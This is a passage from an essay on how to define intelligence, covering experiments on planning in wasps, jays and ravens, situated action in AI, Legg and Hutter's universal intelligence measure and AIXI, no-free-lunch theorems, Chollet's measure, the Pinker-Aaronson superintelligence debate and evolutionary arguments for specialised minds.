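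The most systematic test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and drew the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore fairly common, but not the rule Wooldridge described.

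Keijzer's correction does not show that the wasps plan, because a wasp that skips the inspection on the fifth trial may only have become less responsive to a cue she has just met four times. The repetition does not show that a wasp is stupid, either. Walter Teschner, who studied digger wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the visit to turn round, so leaving it out would mean learning a new way to turn. Brockmann thought the repeated repositioning helped because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in carelessly. The best candidate for something more than routine is a wasp that Teschner watched on a steep slope, where caterpillars slide away on their own. After six failures, she gripped the caterpillar in the middle, set it down above the opening and held it back with her legs while she turned. Even this could be trial and error, since an observer sees only the attempts,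 not what led to them.

### Breakfast for jays

Better evidence of planning would come from an animal that prepares for a need it doesn't yet have, without having practised the preparation. Western scrub jays are good candidates because they store, or cache, food, and Caroline Raby and colleagues tested them in 2007. According to Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead*, eight jays spent six mornings alternating between two compartments, only one of which provided breakfast. Science News' *Bird Plans* adds that birds in the other compartment went without food for two hours, and that the researchers ground up the food in this phase so the birds couldn't cache it. On the last evening, the jays received whole pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment, and they hid many more in the one where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different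 food for breakfast, and the jays tended to stock each compartment with the food it had lacked.

The jays could cache only once, so they couldn't have learned from the results of earlier caching in the experiment. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News that these were the first results in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously". However, she also suggested an explanation that involves no foresight. Jays may tend to hide a food where they have not come across it before, which would spread their stores more evenly and protect the food from thieves.

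*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Each bird visited three compartments in rotation over nine days, while the food alternated between two kinds. A jay might find peanuts in the first compartment on days one and seven, and macadamia nuts on day four. If the pattern continued, that compartment would have macadamia nuts again on day ten. A bird making up for past shortages would therefore hide macadamia nuts there, while a bird preparing for day ten would hide peanuts.

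The jays did neither. In two experiments, with nine birds and then eight, the best explanation was that they had spread their caches evenly across the compartments. These results are weak evidence against planning in the original study, because the birds belonged to a different species and would have had to extrapolate two overlapping cycles, which many people would fail to notice. But they don't support foresight either, and *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of research on animal memory, notes that scrub jays have shown the original effect but Canada jays, a related species, have not.

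### Stones and tokens for ravens

Even if jays do plan, they might plan only when caching, through a mechanism that evolved for that purpose. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore chose tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. They taught the birds to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token with a human for food. They then offered each bird a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones, when neither the box nor the trading partner was there. Five ravens took part, four in each task, though one dropped out of the later stone trials because she had found a way to open the box without a stone.

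| Experiment | Time until the object was useful | Small reward also on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

If the birds had chosen at random, they would have picked the right object a quarter of the time in the first two experiments and a fifth of the time in the others. They usually went on to use what they had chosen. In the overnight experiment, for example, they chose and used the stone in 16 of 18 trials and the token in 23 of 24.

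Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize the first trials, in which all the birds chose correctly in both tasks before the experiment could have rewarded them for doing so. They also note that the ravens resisted the small reward more often when the larger one would come sooner. They argue that the delay should have made no difference if the stone or token had simply become attractive in itself.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learning rule with no foresight can produce much the same pattern. His simulated animal stores two kinds of number. One is the value $v$ of performing behaviour $B$ in situation $S$, and the other is the value $w$ that a situation acquires because of what tends to follow it. When the behaviour leads to a new situation $S'$, which has an inborn value $u$, both numbers move towards the total value of $S'$:

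$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_{S} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_{S})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. The animal then chooses among its behaviours at random, but strongly favours those with a high $v$.

Suppose the good food has a value of 6, as it did in Lind's simulations, all acquired values start at zero, and actions cost nothing. After one exchange, the human who asks for the token acquires a value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. On the second exchange, the token acquires a fifth of that, 0.24, because it leads to the human. Value continues to pass back to the token in this way, and after 35 exchanges, the number the ravens had in training, the token is worth almost 6, compared with 2 for the small reward. An animal that learns this way will choose the token over the small reward on the first trial of the experiment,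 without representing anything that will happen 15 minutes later.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each task. Like the ravens, they did well in the first experiment, less well in the third and almost perfectly in the fourth. He thinks they improved in the fourth because every correct choice now led to food at once. The simulated animals did worse than the real birds in the stone task, perhaps because hand-raised ravens have a lot of useful experience that the model did not include. When Lind removed the acquired value $w$, the model failed, so the simplest kind of association cannot explain the results.

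Lind concludes that nobody can rule out associative learning as the explanation, which is weaker than saying that ravens don't plan. His model doesn't cover the caching experiments, for instance. He also mentions that programs using associative learning have beaten human champions at Go and chess, but this doesn't help his argument much, because the programs he cites combined learned values with planning, in the form of a search through possible continuations of the game.

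The useful object in the raven experiments was always worth taking, so a planner and a creature of habit would make the same choice. Suppose instead that a trained raven, with no tokens around, watched the human refuse to trade. A bird that chose tokens because it predicted an exchange should lose interest in them at once. Lind's simulated bird would still take the next token it saw, because the token's stored value changes only when the token itself leads to a disappointing result. The experiments on rats and levers use the same logic, and Lind recommends tests of that kind.

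### Acting without a plan

If habits and acquired values can account for so much of what ravens do, they may account for a good deal of what people do too. In the 1980s several researchers argued that AI had put far too much emphasis on plans. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people struggling with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. Its designers had given it a plan of what a user would do at each stage. When users did something else, the machine still interpreted their actions according to the plan, and its instructions confused them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman compares plans to a canoeist's thoughts before running rapids. The canoeist may decide to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water she depends on skill and on what the current is doing. Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource people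 use when they act, and does not determine what they do.

Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar point with Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees that are trying to sting it. Pengi kept track of things by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and responded to them from moment to moment without building plans. In this game, a detailed plan would be out of date before the penguin could carry it out.

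Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, and higher layers made the robot wander and explore. Each layer connected sensors fairly directly to motors, and the robot did not use a central model of the world to decide what to do. One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember or predict.

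These examples show that behaviour can be flexible and directed at a goal without a plan. They don't show that planning is generally unnecessary, because in all of them feedback comes quickly and most mistakes do little harm. The canoeist is a partial exception, and she does look at the rapids before she sets off. Reacting is much less useful to someone crossing a desert, who has to decide how much water to carry before she is thirsty.

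Defenders of planning also reply that the critics attack an unusually rigid kind of plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out in 1987 that people's plans are normally partial. Someone may decide in March to spend August in Greece and leave the choice of ferry until she gets there. Planning programs can also leave some decisions open, by fixing the order of two actions only if one would interfere with the other. A planner can also check the result of each step and replan when something goes wrong. Even Shakey, the robot that used the STRIPS planner, had a program that monitored progress and could skip or repeat steps. This answers the complaint that plans are brittle, and Suchman could accept most of it, since she never denied that people make plans. Replanning doesn't help much in a fast video game, where there is no time for it.

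Simple rules of reaction can solve the three-block problem without planning, even though the obvious first move can be the wrong one. One rule could be to move any clear block that is in the wrong place to the table, and another could be to add the next block to a tower whenever everything below it is right. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that a system with a ready response to every situation would need an impossibly large store of responses. Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program that stacked lettered blocks to spell a word without planning or such a store. Blockhead worked because Chapman had thought ahead and found some structure in the problem that a few rules could exploit.

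### Does planning belong in the definition?

The argument for including planning in the definition of intelligence is that some problems seem to require it. If a situation is new, an early mistake is irreversible, and feedback comes too late, then a system without foresight can succeed only by luck or with solutions from elsewhere, such as natural selection, training or a programmer. Cosmides and Tooby's improvisational intelligence, which deals with novel problems, must therefore depend heavily on planning.

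But much of what people call intelligent doesn't fit this description. A nurse who calms a frightened patient adjusts what she says to each change in his face, and may have no sequence of actions in mind. If intelligence required a plan, her skill wouldn't count unless the word "plan" were stretched to cover any sensible response. Planning isn't sufficient for intelligence either. The simple version of means-ends analysis plans every move in the block problem and still builds the tower, takes it apart and builds it again.

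Planning is therefore better seen as one means of satisfying the goal-based definition, and the most important one when trial and error is impractical. This limits what critics can infer when a system doesn't plan. Someone who calls a system's intelligence ersatz because it never looks ahead has named a definite property, and a test like the one with the untradeable token could show whether the system has it. But the same standard would make the woman's intelligence ersatz while she drives to work out of habit, since she doesn't look ahead until she remembers the dentist.

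## Breadth across domains

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could look further ahead than any person, but only in chess. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Pinker's and McCarthy's definitions do not specify how much breadth should count, but Legg and Hutter include it in theirs: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

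### A score for every agent

To express this sentence as a formula, Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that can learn will notice and change its guess.

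The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the same agent can face a coin game, a maze or chess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a rat, and they did not want to assume that a machine would understand instructions either. An agent's universal intelligence is then:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

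- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
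- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Sigma$ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give so that their definition doesn't need an adjustable setting for patience. Without a limit, which of two agents is better can depend on how much early rewards matter. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. With a fixed total, each environment determines how its rewards are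 spread over time.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that bet on simple patterns do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

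Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They are unsure where humans would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by simplicity and by fit with its experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate $K$ in general.

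### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each. Now suppose someone changes the reference machine to one on which A has a complexity of 3 bits and C has a complexity of 1 bit.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
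|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, the specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375. The specialist scores higher even though it gets zero in two of the three environments, so a broader agent doesn't always score higher on this measure. Deep Blue scores badly partly because chess takes many bits to describe, and a machine that did equally well at just one very simple game could score much better.

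On the second machine, the specialist falls to 0.125 while the generalist stays at 0.4375. Only the language for describing the environments has changed, and each agent would still do exactly what it did before in every environment.

In the theory of complexity, changing the reference machine usually matters much less than this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to $K$. If a string's shortest description takes a million bits, a few hundred more hardly matter. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, $K$ is an exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the example, two extra bits divided A's weight by four and reversed the ranking.

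### Machines that make AIXI stupid

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be without some restriction on the choice of machine. They called the resulting score "entirely subjective", even though Hutter had helped devise the measure.

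One of their proofs defines an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", the maximum reward forever. They then choose a machine that puts, say, 99.9 percent of the weight on this environment. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

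Another proof keeps the measure the same but has AIXI reason with a badly chosen machine. On that machine, AIXI starts out assigning a high probability to being sent to hell if it departs from some fixed routine. While it follows the routine, its observations are the same whether or not the threat is real, so that probability never falls. AIXI will try something else only if the reward it expects from the routine falls close to zero. Leike and Hutter give the example of a routine that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI could follow it indefinitely, though random guessing would do better. They also prove that for any computable routine, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which the routine scores almost as high as any agent can.

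Prediction alone is more robust. Changing the machine alters the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis that restates these results.

A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of what it did. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning agents, discusses AIXI's failure to converge on the best behaviour and notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. But exploration improves the agent and does not determine which machine to use for scoring it.

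Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural, so it is unclear how to allow only natural ones. Requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave someone to choose the standard. The rule also might not exclude much. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine that keeps AIXI following its routine unless its expected future reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

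The measure is still objective in the way that a price index is. Once statisticians have chosen a basket of goods, the index has a definite value, but a different basket may show that a different city is more expensive. If one city is more expensive for every item, the basket doesn't matter. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments, doing at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes what its rival does. Comparisons that hold up therefore need a narrower set of environments, which people have to choose. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and had to pick a programming language for the environments.

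### No free lunch

Another objection is that broad ability is impossible. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. For example, suppose that all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, and a learner has seen 0, 0. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue and one that expects it to break will each be right half the time.

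The result depends on treating all sequences as equally likely. If each bit repeats the last one nine times out of ten, the first learner is right 90 percent of the time and the second only 10 percent. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorems' assumption absurd for real situations, because the world is full of structure. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that their measure doesn't weight all environments equally, though they leave open whether another theorem might limit the agents that a computer can run.

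Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when the theorem holds for searching among possible solutions. If all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that for each problem in the set, the set also contains every problem made by shuffling the values of the solutions. For example, a set that includes a map of a smooth hill must also include every map with the same heights rearranged. Climbing uphill is useless on most of those maps, because the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

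Very few sets meet this condition. With ten possible solutions, each either good or bad, there are 1,024 problems and more than $10^{308}$ sets of problems, of which only 2,047 are closed under permutation. This count is not strong evidence about real problems, since the sets found in nature aren't chosen at random. A better reason to think the theorem doesn't apply to real problems is that neighbouring solutions usually have similar values, and shuffling the values would destroy this pattern.

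There is also direct evidence that one method can exploit regularities in different domains. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real data sets are highly compressible, unlike almost all data drawn uniformly at random, and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. Even networks designed for images have biases that are useful on tabular data.

The theorem does leave specialists an advantage in their own domains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving. Tooby's stronger claim, his "iron law" of intelligence, is that a program that makes a system clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this claim only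 when the regularities that help with one problem are misleading on another.

### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter give full credit to an agent whose answers are built in. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this confuses intelligence with skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a system with unlimited prior knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to cope with new ones. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

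If two students reach the same standard in Spanish after 100 hours of lessons, but one already spoke Italian, the other has done more with less prior knowledge. Similarly, a child who has practised adding two-digit numbers and can then add four-digit ones has generalised further than a child who can only add more two-digit numbers. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises Chollet's measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

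In the first exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker says that GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. A test of language skill alone would miss this difference. But the comparison doesn't settle which learner is more efficient, because children also start with whatever evolution has given them, and nobody knows how much training text that is equivalent to.

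Legg and Hutter's measure partly reflects learning speed, since a slow learner misses out on early rewards. They exclude efficient use of computing power, and point out that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition concerns efficiency in using experience and prior knowledge, so the rat is not a counterexample to it.

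The formal version of Chollet's measure uses the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so it may not escape the problem of choosing a reference machine. Chollet responds partly by giving up universality. He thinks intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, which still has to be chosen, but he makes that choice openly. He also thinks tests of general AI should compare it with humans and assume similar prior knowledge, an idea behind the ARC puzzles he designed.

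A more basic worry is that intelligence involves more than learning. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. The amnesiac who can still solve a hard puzzle is as much a problem for Chollet as for Coelho Mollo. Chollet's measure is best at detecting when a system's success comes from preparation, which is one specific thing people may mean by ersatz intelligence.

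### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker doubts that there is any such thing as general intelligence to measure, apart from the statistical factor $g$. His argument of 2022 goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. Whether a strategy is intelligent therefore depends on the goal and the environment.
3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something else has to build it into the system.
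4. No physical system knows every law of the world it inhabits.
5. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

He concludes that there will be only "better and better gadgets", not an all-powerful superintelligence. He sees no reason to care whether the best driving system would also be a good babysitter.

The fourth premise is true and rules out omniscience, but a system can be ignorant of many things and still be good at many others. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Andrew Gauthier identified the main mistake in the argument, which is to confuse a strategy with the system that produces it. A basketball coach who moves from a professional team to a college needs new tactics, but she can work them out by reading the rules and watching a few games. Goals also have a lot in common, so being able to remember where things are, predict what other people will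 do and notice mistakes helps with most of them.

Pinker's conclusion is more defensible if it means that a system has a separate level of ability for each goal and environment. Legg and Hutter could accept that, since their formula adds up such abilities. Pinker also says that no logician has ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence. Another commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, replied that AIXI is not a bad model of an ideal learner. That is a fair answer to Pinker's literal claim, but AIXI is ideal only relative to a reference machine, so it doesn't settle whether there is a single standard of intelligence.

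Whether engineers will produce only gadgets is an empirical question. The computer scientist Boaz Barak noted in the same discussion that one language model could already complete both text and code. He proposed a modest standard of "useful general intelligence", a system that could be an above-average worker in 80 percent of professions, perhaps starting with those that people can do remotely. Meeting it requires neither omniscience nor a theory of what those professions have in common.

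### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, but thinks he can describe something that almost anyone would call superintelligent. If the mind is a kind of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the simulation a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all sped up and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. If such a group would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, he argues, then superintelligence is a coherent idea, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

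Pinker replied that AI was not heading in this direction, since current systems did not think as Einstein did, by visualising physical situations and manipulating equations. He added that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". He thought Einstein had poor judgement on quantum physics, and noted that Einstein's remedy for the threat of war was a world government. He argued that a computer producing such advice in seconds would not be superintelligent. He also repeated that raw speed does little to help search an exponentially large space of theories. Finally, he argued that science depends on particle accelerators, clinical trials and other experiments whose pace does not depend on how fast scientists think, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

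Aaronson thought the point about search didn't apply, because the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the space of theories, and the extra speed would add to it. He seems right. The point about experiments is stronger, but it doesn't hold for every discovery. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, thought the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862. If so, physicists spent the next 43 years at least partly waiting for an idea, and a faster thinker might have saved them much of that time.

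Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who took part in the original correspondence, gave a better reason to doubt how much the speed would add. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. At a thousand times the speed, this man would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. Einstein would have made his known discoveries sooner, but nobody can be confident how many more he would have made. Aaronson's example makes it plausible that a machine could far surpass people in some important kinds of thinking, but it doesn't show how far the advantage would extend.

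In their second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's superpowers. Anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength in one body, he argued, but no single physiology called "superpower" explains them all. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums, all of which a general-purpose computer can now do. Pinker could answer that the computer does them with different programs, each of which people had to write. The analogy shows that very different abilities can share one mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether one learning process can replace all those programmers, which is the point in dispute.

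Aaronson also argued that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is physically possible, because the width of the birth canal and the need to save energy kept them small, and they did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. Pinker replied that many possible things, such as the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s, never happen because they are difficult and not worth the trouble. His reply is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, but he was no longer arguing that the idea is incoherent.

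### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) accept part of each side's case. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by how many kinds of goal a system can reach in how many kinds of environment, and like Pinker they require it to do so using information. But they deny that anyone can reduce this ability to a single scale without making arbitrary choices. Someone could divide all mental tasks into types, weight each type and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose different types and weights, with about as much justification, and get a very different result.

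The three-environment example is a small instance of this problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think the usual choice of tasks favors humans. People are helpless in the deep sea or interstellar space, and they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A dolphin that judged people's intelligence by their echolocation would make the same mistake as someone who called a computer stupid because it didn't work in a desert without electricity.

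The lack of a single scale doesn't make all comparisons arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. If one system does better than another at every task on a list, it scores higher however the tasks are weighted. For the same reason, their expectation that people will probably continue to outperform AI at some things does not follow from the lack of a single scale. One car can be faster, safer and cheaper than another even though there is no single correct way to combine speed, safety and price.

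Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it works, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. AI is strange because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, engineers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Some critics infer that such programs have not learned the concepts behind their labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, and that nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They also cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

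They conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has general intelligence. This is a good rule for isolated results. But a program that mislabels altered photographs of every kind is weak at recognising objects, whatever the explanation, and a system with many such weaknesses in different domains is less general than its successes suggested.

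## The evolutionary argument for specialised intelligence

People play chess, perform surgery and fill in tax forms, although evolution did not prepare them for any of these. The traditional explanation is that humans have a powerful all-purpose ability to learn and reason, which replaced the instincts that guide other animals. Cosmides and Tooby instead believe that human versatility depends on many narrow mental programs, and that an all-purpose ability would be feeble without them.

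### The ant and the hunter

A desert ant can wander a long way over ground with few landmarks, find food and walk home in a straight line. It keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. If it has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. This ability is dedicated intelligence, which Cosmides and Tooby define as good design for solving a fixed set of adaptive problems. An adaptive problem is a condition that recurred during a species' evolution and whose solution helped individuals or their relatives to reproduce.

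They compare this ant with a second one that meanders but also gets home. The second ant's navigation is less intelligent, because it wastes energy and leaves her exposed to predators for longer. This judgement depends on how well the design works on average in the conditions that the ant's ancestors faced, not on a single journey. Outside those conditions, the design can fail badly. If someone picks up the first ant as she sets off for home and puts her down elsewhere, she walks in the direction that would have led home from where she was picked up.

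An animal can have dedicated intelligence without representing a goal. A tick drops from its perch when it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. Cosmides and Tooby count this simple response to a smell as intelligent, so their definition is much broader than Pinker's.

Improvisational intelligence also includes components designed to exploit conditions that are local, or that are temporary relative to the history of the species rather than the life of the individual. A bison chooses its grass in much the same way wherever bison live, but a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa may tip his arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Selection can't have built a program for using that beetle, since most humans have never lived near one.

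Cosmides and Tooby therefore accept that humans have improvisational intelligence, and say that Pinker's definition captures much of what they mean by it. But they think that dedicated programs explain a very large share of human thought and action, and that improvisation is hard to evolve and to explain. If it were easy to evolve, they argue, many species should have it, but they believe that only one lineage in four billion years has acquired it in this form.

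### Different standards of success

Their argument for specialised programs has four premises:

1. What counts as success differs from one adaptive problem to another.
2. Animals need to exploit some regularities that none of them could learn in one lifetime.
3. A general method of search, without help, faces too many possibilities.
4. Natural selection keeps the designs that deal best with recurring problems.

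They conclude that selection favours minds with many specialised programs.

To support the first premise, Cosmides and Tooby imagine an engineer who builds a woman with excellent criteria for choosing food and no others. When she needs a mate, she applies those criteria and picks a goat cheese pizza. She can't get better criteria from her surroundings, either. Nothing in dung, for example, determines the right response to it. Its smell repels people but attracts female dung flies, which lay their eggs there, as Cosmides and Tooby point out in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*.

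This is a good argument against a mind with no built-in preferences at all. But Cosmides and Tooby infer that there must be at least one evolved program for every domain with its own standard of success. This doesn't follow if a program means a separate way of solving problems. A taxi driver needs a different address for each passenger, but she can use the same knowledge of the streets to find every address.

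The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) develop this alternative in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*. They argue that evolution gave people motives, such as hunger, lust and the desire for status, which create problems to solve but don't determine how people solve them. A hungry child may cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Whichever method the child uses, the child can tell that the problem is solved by feeling satisfied. On this view the motives are specialised, but at least some of the means of satisfying them are general.

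The premise also depends on there being a definite number of adaptive problems. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor had described domains by the kind of input that activates a mechanism, such as faces or speech. Evolutionary psychologists usually describe them by the problem to be solved, which makes them harder to count. In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) ask whether avoiding predators and finding a mate are two problems, or two parts of the single problem of leaving descendants. They explain that Cosmides and Tooby worked on the assumption that each mental mechanism would match one of the middle-sized theories in evolutionary biology, such as the theory of cooperation between unrelated individuals. That was a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but biologists' divisions of the problem of survival may not match how natural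 selection has divided up the mind.

A crab's shell is a simpler case. It protects the crab from predators that cut and from predators that crush. We could count these as two domains, which would make the shell a fairly general defence, or count being attacked as one domain, which would make it a specialised one. In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler and the psychologist Anthony Atkinson find no reason to prefer either description, and conclude that whether a mechanism is specialised can depend on how finely one describes the problem. Not every comparison is arbitrary, since no sensible description would make the shell good at pumping blood. But a claim about hundreds of specialised programs has little content until someone says what counts as one problem.

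### Knowledge that nobody could learn in time

The second premise is that experience sometimes can't provide what an animal needs to know. For example, Cosmides and Tooby hold that what children hear is compatible with too many grammars, so children can learn a language only if they start with assumptions that all human languages satisfy. They also describe experiments in which infants of two and a half months looked surprised when one object appeared to pass through another, as if they expected objects to be solid.

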